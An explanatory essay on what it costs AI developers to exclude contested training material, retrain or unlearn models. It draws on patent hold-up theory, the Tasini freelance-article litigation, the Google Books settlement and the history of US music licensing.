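# Keeping material out of AI models: the economics of filtering before training and removal afterwards

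## Filtering, retraining and unlearning: what each costs a developer

An AI model gets its abilities from the text, images or sound its developer trains it on, and some of that material is contested. A novelist may not have agreed to the use of a book, a person may want private details removed, and some scientific papers contain knowledge that could help someone build a biological weapon. The developer can leave such material out before training, or train on it and deal with any objections later. Leaving a file out is cheap, at least once somebody has found it. Removing its effects from a finished model can cost as much as making the model again, and the cheaper methods come with weaker guarantees. This difference in cost affects how developers bargain with publishers and record companies, and how thoroughly anyone removes dangerous knowledge.

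### How training spreads one document across a model

A language model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, and a fixed procedure that uses them to predict what comes next in a text. The weights start out random, so the first predictions are worthless. The developer's software takes a batch of text, cuts it into tokens (words or pieces of words), runs the model on it, and measures how much probability the model gave to each token that came next. It then works out whether raising or lowering each weight slightly would have improved the predictions, and adjusts all the weights accordingly. Pretraining, the first and most expensive stage, repeats this batch by batch over trillions of tokens. In shorter stages that follow, the developer trains the model to answer questions and follow instructions. Models that make pictures or music predict something other than words, but developers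 set their weights through the same kind of repeated adjustment.

A single novel in the training data contributes to only a handful of the many updates made during training. Each update changes weights throughout the model, and every later update builds on the earlier ones. Much of what the novel contributes, such as how dialogue works or what people keep in kitchens, also comes from thousands of other books, but some of it may come from that novel alone. Memorisation means that a model retains a training work closely enough to reproduce it.

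Nobody can find a training example inside a model's weights and delete it, even if the model has memorised the passage. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024), a paper by more than thirty computer scientists and lawyers, contrasts this with a database, where an administrator can find a record and delete it. The training dataset is a database, so taking a document out of it before training is an ordinary deletion.

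### What a developer can do, before and after

Data exclusion, or filtering, means leaving chosen material out of the data before training a model. The work is in finding that material. Dropping one newspaper's website is easy, but dropping Harry Potter means finding every reference to him in a trillion tokens. *Machine Unlearning in 2024* (Liu, 2024) uses this example to show how much labour the search can take. Bogen and colleagues give a similar example with Spider-Man. A filter that catches only the official pictures misses people in Halloween costumes, while one that catches spiders, comic books and the colours red and blue removes far more than intended. A developer can avoid the search by buying a licence before training on the material, at whatever price the rights holder charges.

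Post-hoc removal is any attempt to remove the effects of chosen material from a model that already exists. The most thorough kind is retraining, which means training a new model from scratch on data without the material. Researchers often call this the gold standard, because data that never entered training cannot have affected the weights. But retraining is often prohibitively expensive, and it does not guarantee that the new model won't produce similar outputs. Bogen and colleagues give the example of CommonCanvas, an image model that can produce Mickey Mouse even though its training set held no unlicensed copyrighted pictures of him, only personal photographs in which he appears.

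Unlearning means changing an existing model's weights, without full retraining, so that it behaves as if it had not learned the material. Unlearning can be exact or approximate, and the difference considerably affects what a developer can promise a court.

Exact unlearning gives a result that matches retraining. In SISA, the best-known scheme, the developer splits the training data into N parts, trains a separate model on each and combines their answers. To remove a document, the developer retrains only the model that trained on it, which Liu puts at about 1/N of the full cost, or less if the developer has kept intermediate copies. With twenty parts, a $200 million retraining would become a $10 million one. But large models owe much of their strength to training one big network on all the data, which SISA prevents. A developer also can't add SISA after training. Bogen and colleagues name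 Meta's Llama 3 405B as a large model that nobody can now make compatible with it.

Approximate unlearning starts from the finished weights and aims for a model that behaves roughly as a retrained one would. Some methods guarantee this closeness mathematically, for instance by adding noise during training so that no single example can change the result much. According to Liu, these methods tend to reduce accuracy, require too much memory for large models, and give weaker guarantees as removal requests accumulate. Most unlearning of language models therefore consists of further training without such a guarantee. The developer adjusts the weights to make the unwanted text less likely, trains a little on material worth keeping to preserve other abilities, and tests the result. One attempt to unlearn Harry Potter used GPT-4 to write alternative passages for this training, such as ones in which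 Potter studies baking instead of magic.

All this costs very little compared with pretraining, but the developer can't be sure whether the material has gone or has merely stopped showing up in the tests. Two different datasets can lead to the same weights, so, as Liu explains, a developer may be unable to show from the weights alone that the forgetting took place. With exact unlearning, the developer can prove it using a record of which part of the data trained which component, provided the auditor trusts the record.

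An output filter stops a model from showing certain material to users but leaves the weights unchanged. Bogen and colleagues point out that a filter able to catch Spider-Man probably has to contain a good deal of information about Spider-Man, so the system as a whole still holds that information. Rights holders recognize that blocking material doesn't remove it from the system. In the music publishers' lawsuit against Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, Anthropic's Jared Kaplan (2024) told the court that the publishers wanted the company to keep the guardrails that block their lyrics and also wanted a further prohibition.

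Finally, the developer can keep the same weights in service and pay damages for past copying, a licence fee for continued use, or both.

### The price of training a frontier model again

The most detailed public estimate of the cost of a single large training run is for xAI's Grok 4, which the research institute Epoch AI puts at about $490 million. Epoch multiplied an estimated 246 million hours on Nvidia H100 chips by a rental price of around $2 an hour. It then checked the result against the depreciation of purchased chips plus electricity, and got the same figure. The uncertainty is considerable because the estimate of chip hours relies on xAI's public statements, which were often vague.

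Retraining a model takes time and computing capacity as well as money. Epoch AI estimates that the final training run for OpenAI's GPT-4.5 took 90 to 165 days on between 40,000 and 100,000 H100s. A developer ordered to stop using such a model would need three to five months to train another, even if the chips were available immediately, and would have to divert those chips from other work.

Retraining a model does not repeat every cost of developing it. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, found that the final runs for OpenAI's released models took about $500 million of the $5 billion the company spent on research and development computing in 2024. Most of the rest went on experiments, synthetic data and unreleased models. At two much smaller Chinese developers, final runs took roughly $27 million of Z.ai's $216 million budget (12.3%)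 and $32 million of MiniMax's $141 million (22.6%). Because the developer already knows which recipe worked, retraining should cost closer to the final run than to the whole programme. It should also require less spending on research staff, who accounted for 29–49% of development costs in *How much does it cost to train frontier AI models?* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024), against 47–67% for hardware and 2–6% for energy. Synthetic data may be an exception, because if the contested model wrote some of the training text for its successors, somebody has to decide whether that text must be removed too.

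Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) reports that the cost of frontier training is rising 3.5-fold a year, while a dollar spent on AI chips buys 49% more performance each year. Repeating an old training run therefore gets cheaper over time, even though the newest runs are increasingly expensive to repeat. If rental prices tracked the improvement in chip performance per dollar, repeating the Grok 4 run two years later would cost about $220 million.

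Even the full $490 million is small compared with what the leading developers now spend. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts Anthropic's bill for computing and infrastructure at just under $10 billion for July to September 2026, so a run the size of Grok 4's would equal less than five days of that spending. The months of delay would probably hurt such a company more than the expense, though the same expense may put a small developer out of business.

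### A rule for choosing

A developer with contested material can exclude it before training or train on it. If it excludes the material, it pays for filtering and loses whatever the data would have added to the model. If it trains on the material, it pays only when a dispute comes. It then owes damages for past use and chooses the cheapest way to deal with future use.

Cost of exclusion = F + V

Cost of waiting = p × (D + min(S, R, U + r))

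"Min" means the smallest of the three amounts in the brackets. The figures in the table are in millions of dollars and are invented to show how the rule works.

| Symbol | Meaning | Invented value |
|---|---|---|
| F | filtering the data | 1 |
| V | value lost with the data | 20 |
| p | chance of a dispute | varies |
| D | damages for past use | 100 |
| S | licence bought afterwards | 50 |
| R | retraining without the material | 200 |
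| U | unlearning | 2 |
| r | residual exposure after unlearning | 30 |

Residual exposure is the legal or safety cost that a developer still faces after an incomplete removal. In a copyright case, it might be a second lawsuit when the model reproduces a lyric that was supposed to have been removed. For hazardous knowledge, it depends partly on tamper resistance, meaning how much further training a model withstands before a removed capability returns. Retraining also leaves some residual exposure, as the CommonCanvas example suggests, and the retrained model lacks the benefit of the excluded data. The figure of 200 has to include both of these as well as the cost of the chips.

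Excluding the material costs 21. After a dispute, the cheapest option is to unlearn the material and accept the exposure, which costs 32, or 132 with damages. If the chance of a dispute is 0.3, training on the material and dealing with any dispute later costs 39.6 on average, so the developer should exclude it. If the chance is 0.1, the same approach costs 13.2 on average, so the developer should train on the material and accept the risk. The two options cost the same when the chance is 21/132, or about 0.16. A licence bought in advance is therefore worth at most 21 to the developer when the chance of a dispute is 0.3, and at most 13.2 when it is 0.1.

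In this example, cheap unlearning does little to make developers careless. Without unlearning, the developer buys the licence for 50, so a dispute costs 150 and the break-even chance drops only to 0.14, because damages (D) make up most of the cost. If D is zero, exclusion costs less when the chance of a dispute is above 0.42 without unlearning, or above 0.66 with it. Cheap removal therefore matters most where developers pay little for past use.

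The rule counts only costs that the developer bears. If a harm falls on third parties and no court or regulator ever makes the developer pay for it, it does not enter D or r, however large it is.

### Hold-up

The licence price of 50 in the example was arbitrary, and a rights holder who can make the developer stop using the model has no reason to settle on it. Without unlearning, the holder can ask up to 200 for continued use, because above that the developer would rather retrain. With unlearning, the ceiling falls to 32, even though the contested book contributes just as much to the model. Economists use the term hold-up for a rights holder's power to charge more once the other side has made an investment that is costly to undo.

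The standard analysis comes from a patent law paper, *Patent Holdup and Royalty Stacking* (Lemley and Shapiro, 2007), which considers a firm that already sells a complex product when a patent holder claims one of its features. The paper's benchmark is the royalty the two sides would agree on if redesign were free. This equals the patent holder's share of the feature's value, multiplied by the chance that the patent holds up in court. In its example, the feature adds $1 to a product that earns $10 a unit, the patent has a 40% chance of holding up, and the sides bargain equally well, so the benchmark is 20 cents a unit.

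Suppose that losing in court would also force the firm off the market while it redesigns. The redesign costs 20% of the feature's total value, and the interruption costs a tenth of all sales. The firm loses sales of the whole $10 product, though the dispute is over a $1 feature. Lemley and Shapiro calculate that the royalty rises by 110%, to about 42 cents, with 20 points of the increase coming from the redesign and 90 from the lost sales. They also consider a patented feature that adds nothing because an equally good unpatented one was available. Its owner can still collect 24 cents a unit, all of it from hold-up. A single book among millions in a training set is a similar case. Leaving it out might make no measurable difference to the model, but once the model has been trained on it, the book's owner may be able to charge for the cost of removing it.

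In their model, the patent holder bargains over the full cost of redesign and lost sales but gets only a share of it. The 200 and the 32 are likewise maximum payments. If both sides bargain equally well and the rights holder would otherwise get nothing for future use, the payments are 100 and 16.

Hold-up of this kind requires an injunction, a court order to stop, or a credible threat of one. If a court will award only money, the holder cannot make the developer choose between paying and retraining. Until 2006, the US appeals court for patent cases treated injunctions as nearly automatic when a patent holder won. That year, the Supreme Court replaced this practice with a case-by-case test in *eBay v. MercExchange*. Lemley and Shapiro add that hold-up shrinks if courts regularly give the losing side time to redesign before the order takes effect.

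Technology companies that face patent claims, including Apple, Intel and Microsoft, funded their work, and it has critics. Elhauge (2008), in *Do Patent Holdup and Royalty Stacking Lead to Systematically Excessive Royalties?*, argues that the royalties these models predict are often below the optimal rate, and that they look like overcharges only because of the benchmark used. That dispute is about what patent holders deserve. It doesn't affect the ceiling in the AI example, which depends only on what the developer could do instead of paying.

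When several owners make claims against an AI developer, retraining can become cheaper than unlearning. Patent scholars use the term royalty stacking for a similar situation, in which many owners each demand a royalty on the same product. One retraining can leave out every claimant's material at once, whereas unlearning for each claimant in turn adds a new cost and, if the claims are independent, a new residual exposure. At 32 per claim, unlearning costs 192 for six claims and 224 for seven, and retraining is cheaper from the seventh claim on.

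### Waiting, and the next model

The simple rule assumes that the developer loses every dispute. But a court may decide that the use was lawful, in which case the developer never has to remove anything. Lemley and Shapiro call a version of this the "Litigate" strategy, in which the firm fights the case and redesigns only if it loses and cannot then agree on a licence. It suits weak patents and expensive redesigns. With the invented figures, and leaving legal fees aside, a 40% chance of losing cuts the cost of waiting at p = 0.3 from 39.6 to 15.8. Exclusion still costs 21, so waiting is now cheaper. The break-even chance of a dispute rises from 0.16 to about 0.40.

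Exclusion has no such discount. A developer that leaves a book out loses the book's value for certain, even if training on it would have been legal. Lemley and Shapiro find the same thing with patents, where negotiating before a firm has designed its product doesn't cure hold-up. A firm that designs around the patent is certain to go without the feature. If that is the firm's best fallback, it will pay the full price for a patent that may be invalid, which is twice the benchmark if the patent has a one-half chance of holding up in court.

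Waiting also lets a developer learn more before choosing. Suppose the residual exposure of 30 is the average of two equally likely outcomes, 0 and 60, and tests will reveal which is right before the developer has to act. If it is 0, the developer unlearns for 2. If it is 60, it buys the licence for 50. Its expected cost is therefore 26, compared with 32 if it had to commit before the tests. The saving is small, but waiting can also help by revealing changes in licence prices, court rulings and better unlearning methods.

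A retraining figure of 200 is based on a special run made just to remove the material, but Liu notes that many developers already retrain periodically to stay competitive. Liu suggests that a company such as OpenAI could collect removal requests and satisfy them in one batch at the next retraining. Lawmakers could set removal deadlines to match the retraining schedule.

If the successor is about to start training, leaving the material out adds only F + V to its cost. In the example that is 21, less than the 50 for a licence or the 32 for unlearning. The most the rights holder can get therefore also falls to 21, plus whatever the developer would pay to keep the old model running until the new one is ready. A claim is worth far more in a negotiation just after a launch than a few months before the next one.

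With damages of 100 still owed, the cheap successor raises the break-even chance of a dispute only slightly, from 0.16 to 0.17. Without damages, a developer that waits would at worst pay the same 21 one model later, and it would have had the use of the material in the meantime, so exclusion would not be the better choice unless a dispute were certain.

A new model can pick up some of what an older model learned from the contested material, even if the new dataset excludes that material. This can happen through distillation, which developers sometimes use to train a new model to imitate the outputs of an existing one. Removal is harder still for open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. The developer can publish a cleaner version, but it cannot recall or correct the copies other people already have.

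## Freelance articles and Google Books: two publishing disputes over copies already made

Long before anyone sued over AI training, newspaper publishers and Google were sued for copying huge numbers of works without asking the owners. Much like AI developers today, they could pay, remove the works, or fight in court. Removing a work was far easier for them than it is for an AI developer, and the publishers used that to their advantage.

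### The Tasini ruling

In the early 1990s, the New York Times, Newsday and Sports Illustrated bought articles from freelance writers under contracts that gave no permission for electronic use. The publishers also supplied the text of their issues to NEXIS, a searchable database sold to subscribers, and the Times licensed its articles for two CD-ROM collections. Six writers, including Jonathan Tasini, president of the National Writers Union, sued in December 1993 over 21 articles.

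US copyright law lets a newspaper publisher print a freelance article in the issue the writer sold it for, in a revision of that issue, or in a later issue of the same paper. The publishers argued that the databases were revisions, but the Supreme Court disagreed by seven votes to two in *New York Times v. Tasini* (2001). Justice Ginsburg, writing for the majority, pointed out that a subscriber saw each article on the screen separately from the rest of its issue. She wrote that, on the publishers' reasoning, a 400-page novel that quotes a sonnet would be a revision of the sonnet. The publishers had not relied on fair use, which permits some copying without the owner's consent.

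The publishers had warned that losing would leave gaps in the historical record, and historians had filed briefs on both sides. Ginsburg replied that "it hardly follows" that a court must order the articles out of the databases. The Copyright Act says only that a court "may" grant an injunction. Writers and publishers could agree on terms for continued use, and if they failed, courts and Congress could draw on existing licensing arrangements, such as the blanket licence in music, where a single payment covers a whole catalogue. The Court left the remedy to the trial judge.

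In their economic analysis of the case, *Lessons from the Anti-Commons*, Parisi and Sevcenko (2001) distinguish property-type remedies, such as an injunction or the destruction of copies, from liability-type remedies, where the infringer pays money. Ginsburg had left open the possibility that the publishers could pay and keep the articles, but the Times removed them before any court ordered it to.

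### Why the Times deleted

Within three weeks of the ruling, the Times had sent LexisNexis, which ran NEXIS, a list of 115,000 articles to remove. Lasica reported in *After Tasini* (2001) that the articles were by 27,000 authors and dated from 1980 to 1995. Many came from the travel section, the Book Review and the opinion page. Writers could have their work restored if they gave up all claims and accepted no payment. Premer reported in *Justices tell publishers to pay up* (2001) that the offer covered all of a writer's articles or none. A Times spokesman said the paper did not want a court to find that it was infringing wilfully, which can greatly increase damages.

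Other publishers moved more slowly. LexisNexis told Lasica that their requests were "trickling in", and Factiva, a rival database, had received none. Westlaw offered to delete articles if their authors asked. The Wall Street Journal planned to seek waivers from its freelancers, probably without paying them, and to remove the work of anyone who refused.

Deletion took little work because each article sat in the database as a separate file. LexisNexis said the Times's request fell within its normal updating and had needed no extra staff work. Removing one article left the others unchanged, and any subscriber could check the result by searching for the headline. Deletion stopped the infringement from continuing and left the publishers with almost no exposure for future use, but Tasini pointed out that it couldn't erase years of past infringement. The National Writers Union was then estimating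 the industry's liability at between $2.5 billion and $600 billion, according to the legal site FindLaw. A range that wide suggests a bargaining position more than a forecast, though even the low end was alarming.

Finding the freelance articles was the expensive part. The Times had spent most of a decade assembling its list, and an insider at Dow Jones, which owned the Wall Street Journal, told Lasica that the company had never marked freelance articles in its database. But a publisher that wanted to pay its writers individually would have needed the same list, and would then have had to trace and negotiate with each writer. The cost of the search was therefore no reason to pay writers rather than remove their articles.

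Because deletion was cheap, writers also had little power to hold out for a high price. Suppose, using invented figures, that an old article will earn its publisher $3 in future database fees and would cost ten cents to remove. The publisher will pay at most $3.10 to keep it. The most a writer could get for future use was therefore roughly what the article was worth to the archive. Together the 115,000 articles were worth much more, and a union bargaining for all the writers might have won a substantial payment. The Times said it had no plans to negotiate with the union, because the plaintiffs represented only a handful of its freelancers.

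Readers of the archive had no say in the dispute. Writers Write's *Supreme Court Rules in Favor of Freelancers* quotes Arthur Sulzberger Jr., the publisher of the Times, as saying that "everyone loses", including historians and the public. He blamed the ruling for the deletion, but his own company had chosen to delete the articles. Charlotte Douglass, a legal adviser at the US Copyright Office, told Premer that the result would not be "a hole in history" but would make things harder. The articles survived in print and on microfilm, so readers mainly lost the ability to search for them.

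Most of the affected writers lost an audience and, at first, received no money. But some wanted their work taken down. A former freelance journalist objected to old articles competing with a book based partly on them, in a comment on *A Brief Note on Future Infringement* (2011), a law professor's post on the blog The Laboratorium. Tasini said he would count the ruling as a victory even if writers never received an extra penny, because they would control their own work.

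### Seventeen years to a payment

Writers' organisations sued the database companies for compensation in a class action, a lawsuit on behalf of everyone with a similar claim. The companies brought in some 36 publishers, relying partly on contracts in which the publishers had promised to cover such losses. In 2005 the two sides settled for $10 million to $18 million, including legal and administrative costs. Information Today's *Post-Tasini Class Action Case Settling for Up to $18 Million* (2005) reported that 65% of the payment for each article was for past use and 35% for future use. Writers who refused future use gave up the 35%.

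| Copyright status of the article | Payment per article | Share for future use |
|---|---|---|
| Registered in time for statutory damages | $875 to $1,500 | $306 to $525 |
| Registered later | $150, or 12.5% of the original fee if higher | $52.50 or more |
| Never registered | $5 to $60 | $1.75 to $21 |

Statutory damages are sums set by US copyright law for each infringed work, and a plaintiff can collect them without proving actual loss. Few freelancers had registered their articles in time to qualify for these damages. Unregistered articles made up 99% of the claims, according to Mondaq's *Settlement of Freelance Author Copyright Suit Stumbles as Second Circuit Requires Subclassing*.

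The payments for future use ranged from $1.75 to $525, a factor of 300, although whether an article had been registered would not matter to a database subscriber. The settlement therefore priced permission largely by the strength of each writer's legal claim. For the typical unregistered article, future use was priced at a few dollars, about what one would expect when the publisher can delete the article instead.

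Ten writers with unregistered work objected to the settlement. In 2007 the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court in New York, rejected it because the court thought it had no jurisdiction over unregistered works. The New York Times noted that no party had made this argument. In *Reed Elsevier v. Muchnick* (2010), the Supreme Court unanimously reversed. It held that courts could approve the settlement even though some of the works were unregistered, but it expressed no view on whether the settlement was fair.

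The Second Circuit then rejected the settlement again in August 2011. Dowd (2011) explains in *Second Circuit* that if claims exceeded $18 million, only the payments for unregistered articles would shrink. Every plaintiff who helped negotiate the deal also held claims in a better-paid category, so none had only the weakest claims to defend.

In June 2014 the court approved a revised settlement, which raised the maximum payment for an unregistered article to $68.40 (Authors Guild, *Multimillion Settlement of Freelance Suit Against Electronic Databases Granted Final Approval*, 2014). Publishers then delayed payment further by filing 41,000 objections to individual claims. The cheques went out in April 2018 (Authors Guild, *$9 Million Is Paid to Freelance Writers in 17-Year-Old Copyright Suit*, 2018). The 2,494 writers received $9,456,000, an average of about $3,800. They had filed claims for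 600,000 articles, so they received less than $16 per article claimed. The defendants paid another $4.8 million in legal fees and administration, a third of the total.

Tang (2022), in *The Class Action as Licensing and Reform Device*, argues that copyright class actions can serve as a licensing system when rights are scattered among many owners and legislation is stalled. The freelance settlement partly supports this. It set a price for the work of thousands of writers with whom the Times would not negotiate, and it relied on writers to come forward with their own articles. But the process was a poor form of licensing because it took 17 years and a third of the money went to running costs.

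Publishers had found a much cheaper way to get electronic rights to new articles. Most newspapers began adding these rights to their standard freelance contracts in the mid-1990s, and the Authors Guild reports that newspapers and magazines now routinely require freelancers to surrender them. A writer who refused before publication would lose the sale. Publishers could probably have got permission for earlier articles for little money too, if they had asked when they bought them.

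### Google Books

In 2004 Google began scanning books from major research libraries. By 2011 it had scanned more than 12 million, and anyone could search the text and read short excerpts, called snippets. Millions of the books were still in copyright, and Google had not asked the owners for permission. Authors and publishers sued in 2005, and Google's main defence was fair use.

The two sides proposed a settlement in 2008 and revised it in 2009. Google would pay owners who filed a claim between $60 and $300 for each book it had already scanned. It would also be allowed to sell online access to whole books, passing 63% of the revenue to the owners. Google would need the owner's consent to show any part of a book still in print, but it could display and sell an out-of-print book unless the owner objected. It would also have to remove a scanned book within 30 days if the owner demanded it.

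Sixty dollars a book was a modest price for settling past claims, since statutory damages normally start at $750 a work. For a book registered in time, and leaving legal fees aside, settling was cheaper than a trial unless Google's chance of losing was below 8%. The deal also offered Google permission to scan and sell whole books, which it could not have won at trial. Its lawyer acknowledged in court that Google would not have tried to defend doing so.

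That was one of the main reasons Judge Denny Chin rejected the settlement in March 2011 (*The Authors Guild et al v. Google Inc*, 2011). He had little objection to the payment for past scanning, but he objected to the release, the clause that defines which claims the plaintiffs give up. It covered future sales of complete books, while the lawsuit was about scanning and snippets. People who never respond to an ordinary class action lose a claim for past harm, but under this settlement they would also have licensed the future use of their books.

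Chin was also troubled that the settlement would reward Google for copying books without first seeking permission. A lawyer for Microsoft told him that Google's competitors had gone through the "painstaking" and "costly" process of asking. Under the settlement, only Google could have sold access to millions of books whose owners could not be found, since competitors had nobody to buy the same rights from. Chin suggested a deal covering only owners who chose to join, which would have removed most of this advantage.

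The Second Circuit did not object to a release of future claims when it considered the freelance settlement five months later. The Laboratorium reconciles the two decisions by comparing each settlement with its lawsuit. The freelancers had sued over the sale of whole articles in databases, and their settlement allowed that same use. In a comment on the post, the lawyer for the freelance objectors accepts the distinction but doubts that it goes far enough, arguing that the appeals court never explained how a judge can grant rights in the work of people who have not agreed. His objection would apply to any settlement that treats rights holders' silence as permission for future use.

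Without a settlement, the authors' case went ahead. In 2013 the Second Circuit told Chin to decide fair use before deciding whether the case could proceed as a class action. He ruled for Google that November, and the Second Circuit upheld the decision in 2015. *Another Page in the Google Books Saga* (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2015) notes that Judge Pierre Leval carefully limited the ruling to Google's particular uses and the protections around them. In 2016 the Supreme Court declined to hear an appeal. Google kept its search tool and owed the authors nothing, but it never got the right to sell their books without permission.

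Using first and bargaining later worked well for the defendants in both disputes. The publishers of the freelance articles lost in court, but they used the articles for years and paid a small sum long afterwards, while Google won on fair use. An AI developer may also win on fair use, but if it loses, it can't fall back on deletion as the Times did.

### When the work is not a separate file

An AI company can delete a novel from its training library as easily as LexisNexis deleted an article, but that does not change the models it has already trained. The Times offered freelancers a choice between accepting no payment and having their work deleted. A developer can make that offer only for its next model, not for one already in service. In the invented archive example, the publisher would pay up to $3.10 for an article because the article was worth that much. An AI developer facing an injunction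 would instead be bargaining over the cost of removal. The court's choice of remedy therefore matters much more for the developer than for the Times, since an injunction would only have ordered the Times to do what it did anyway.

An output filter is the closest equivalent to the Times's deletions. The freelancers sued over text that subscribers could retrieve. If an author's complaint is that a chatbot reproduces whole passages, a filter that reliably blocks those passages resolves most of the complaint, but it doesn't address an objection to the training itself.

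Users of a model would also lose less than users of NEXIS, who could no longer find the 115,000 deleted articles there. Someone using a model trained without one particular novel would seldom notice, though users would lose more if a large share of all books were removed.

Google's lawyer defended the book settlement partly by arguing that owners could change their minds and withdraw their books at any time. A developer can't promise the same for a trained model's weights. If an owner's silence counted as permission to train on a book, an owner who found out a year later could keep the book out of the next model but not remove it from the current one. A settlement can avoid this problem by not authorizing future use. In Anthropic's settlement over pirated books, authors gave up claims about past copying but kept those about outputs and future conduct, according to the US District Court for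 the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026).

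## How music came to be licensed: blanket licences, samples and YouTube claims

The freelance writers needed a class action and 17 years to get a price for their old articles. Songwriters have had a price fixed by law since 1909, and a radio station can play millions of songs without negotiating over any of them. But a musician who wants to reuse two seconds of someone else's recording must find the owner and ask permission, which the owner may refuse. Each of these arrangements grew out of particular costs, only some of which apply to AI training.

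### Piano rolls and the two-cent licence

In 1900 songwriters and their publishers earned money mainly from sheet music, at about ten cents a copy. Player pianos, which play a tune from holes punched in a paper roll, threatened that income. In *White-Smith Music Publishing Company v. Apollo Company* (1908), the US Supreme Court ruled that a roll was not a copy of the song, because nobody could read the music from it. Manufacturers could therefore sell rolls of any song without paying its writer.

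Congress reversed the ruling a year later but worried about Aeolian, a maker of player pianos that had contracts with many publishers. According to Mostly IP History's *Player Pianos and the Origins of Compulsory Licensing* (2018), people generally understood that Aeolian was behind the White-Smith lawsuit. Critics charged that Aeolian wanted the courts to recognise the new right only once it held licences to most popular music. Many of the company's opponents attended congressional hearings in 1906 to warn of a monopoly.

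The Copyright Act of 1909 therefore gave songwriters the right but limited it. After an owner had allowed one recording of a song, anyone else could make their own for two cents a copy. According to the U.S. Copyright Office's 2015 report *Copyright and the Music Marketplace*, this was the first compulsory licence in US copyright law. *The Seesaw Effect* (Lichtman, 2024) discusses two conventional justifications for regulating music licences, which are the cost of arranging many deals and the market power of whoever controls the songs. In 1909 Congress was mostly concerned with market power, because Aeolian had already made its deals with publishers.

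Lawyers call a licence like this a liability rule, a term from the legal scholars Guido Calabresi and Douglas Melamed. A liability rule lets anyone take something and pay an amount that a court, legislature or other outside body decides, whereas a property rule requires them to buy it at a price its owner accepts. Parisi and Sevcenko made the same distinction between remedies for the freelance articles. A liability rule prevents hold-up, but the outside body has to get the price right.

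Congress kept the licence price at two cents until 1976, when it voted to raise it to 2.75 cents. Two cents in 1909 was worth more than 50 cents in 2014. The rate for a download or a CD track in 2014 was 9.1 cents, so the price had fallen by more than four-fifths in real terms. Owners and record companies may agree on a different price, but no buyer has reason to pay more than the legal one. Publishers and composers still defended the licence when the head of the Copyright Office proposed abolishing it in the 1960s, because they feared disruption. They settled for the extra three-quarters of a cent.

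A price set by law can also depend heavily on which comparisons are available. For some years nobody was sure whether the compulsory licence covered ringtones, so sellers negotiated with publishers and agreed to pay far more than the legal rate for a full song. The Copyright Office decided in 2006 that the licence did apply. Publishers then presented these contracts as evidence of the market price to the Copyright Royalty Board, the three judges who set the rates. The board chose 24 cents for a ringtone, compared with 9.1 cents for a full song.

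### Blanket licences and the courts that price them

A manufacturer knew how many piano rolls it had sold, but performances were much harder to track. Congress gave songwriters the right to charge for performances in 1897, but no songwriter could visit every restaurant and dance hall to find out who was playing what. In 1914 songwriters and publishers founded ASCAP, a collecting society that licenses works and collects royalties for many rights holders at once. By 2015 ASCAP and its main rival, BMI, together represented more than 90% of the songs available for licensing in the United States.

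Both societies mostly sell blanket licences. A bar might pay a yearly fee and a broadcaster a percentage of its revenue. The societies can charge these fees without counting performances, but they still need a count, or at least a sample, to divide the money among their members.

Merges (1996) argues from such cases, in *Contracting into liability rules*, that Congress should be slow to create compulsory licences. Companies that repeatedly trade rights, which Merges calls repeat players, have good reason to build organisations that find owners, value their works and make separate negotiations unnecessary. Car and aircraft manufacturers did something similar by pooling their patents. Merges opposed a compulsory licence for digital multimedia on the grounds that strong property rights push an industry to organise itself.

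Mark Lemley, who also co-wrote the paper on patent hold-up, answered in *Contracting Around Liability Rules* (2012) that parties can bargain around a liability rule too. The Harry Fox Agency, which music publishers set up in 1927, has long done this on a small scale. Its private licences mostly follow the compulsory one, but let record companies report their sales quarterly instead of monthly.

ASCAP and BMI developed without any order from Congress, as Merges's argument requires. But at first they took exclusive rights from their members and sold only blanket licences, so a broadcaster that wanted a few songs had to pay for all of them and couldn't go to the songwriters instead. The Justice Department sued, and in 1941 both societies accepted consent decrees, which are settlements that a court enforces. Under the current decrees, members may also license their songs directly, and the society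 has to license anyone who applies, on the same terms as similar buyers. If the two sides can't agree on a fee, a federal judge in New York, acting as a rate court, sets a reasonable one. The result is close to a compulsory licence, even though songwriters joined the societies voluntarily.

The television network CBS argued that blanket licences still amounted to price fixing. In 1979 the Supreme Court declined to condemn them outright, partly because thousands of separate negotiations would have been impractical and partly because CBS could approach songwriters directly. A rate court can also compare the society's price with the prices in direct deals. DMX, which supplies background music to businesses, signed up many small publishers on favourable terms and used those contracts to argue for lower fees from ASCAP and BMI. It also had a contract with Sony/ATV, one of the largest publishers,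 at the same rate plus a $2.4 million advance and a $300,000 fee. The societies objected that such a deal did not show what other publishers should accept, but they lost on appeal in 2012.

Pandora, an internet radio service, paid the largest publishers more in direct deals than they had been getting through ASCAP and BMI. The two societies had changed their rules to let publishers withdraw their streaming rights, so Pandora negotiated with these publishers itself. The rate courts then ruled that publishers could not withdraw their streaming rights while leaving their other rights with the societies. Publishers see the higher fees as evidence that rate courts underprice songs. But three publishers controlled over 60% of the market, so the fees may instead reflect their bargaining power. A judge cannot infer what a competitive market would charge from either the DMX or the Pandora contracts.

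The Pandora deals also suggest that a few big services and a few big publishers can manage without a collecting society. Priest (2021), in *The Future of Music Copyright Collectives in the Digital Streaming Age*, asks whether collective licensing is still necessary. Collective licensing probably matters most to small publishers and buyers, who could not afford to negotiate every deal separately.

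### Streaming and the Music Modernization Act

A streaming service needs a performance licence for its songs and, because it makes copies on its servers, the kind of licence Congress created for piano rolls. Until recently, anyone using the compulsory licence had to notify each song's owner and report royalties for each song every month. Many songs have several writers, each with a different publisher, and services often couldn't work out whom to pay.

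The Music Modernization Act of 2018 replaced the notices with a blanket licence for digital services. Since January 2021 the Mechanical Licensing Collective (MLC) has collected the royalties, matched recordings to songs and paid the owners. The Act also limited what services owed for earlier infringement if they met certain conditions.

By June 2026 the MLC had nearly 90,000 members and data on more than 54 million songs, and had distributed almost $4 billion in royalties, according to Music Business Worldwide's *US Register of Copyrights continues The MLC's designation*. DIMA's *U.S. Copyright Office's Redesignation of the MLC and DLC* (2026), a statement from the streaming services' trade association, gives a lower figure of over $3.5 billion. The services had spent $250 million setting up and running the MLC, on top of $4 billion in royalties. Administration therefore took about 6% of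 what they paid, compared with a third in the freelance settlement.

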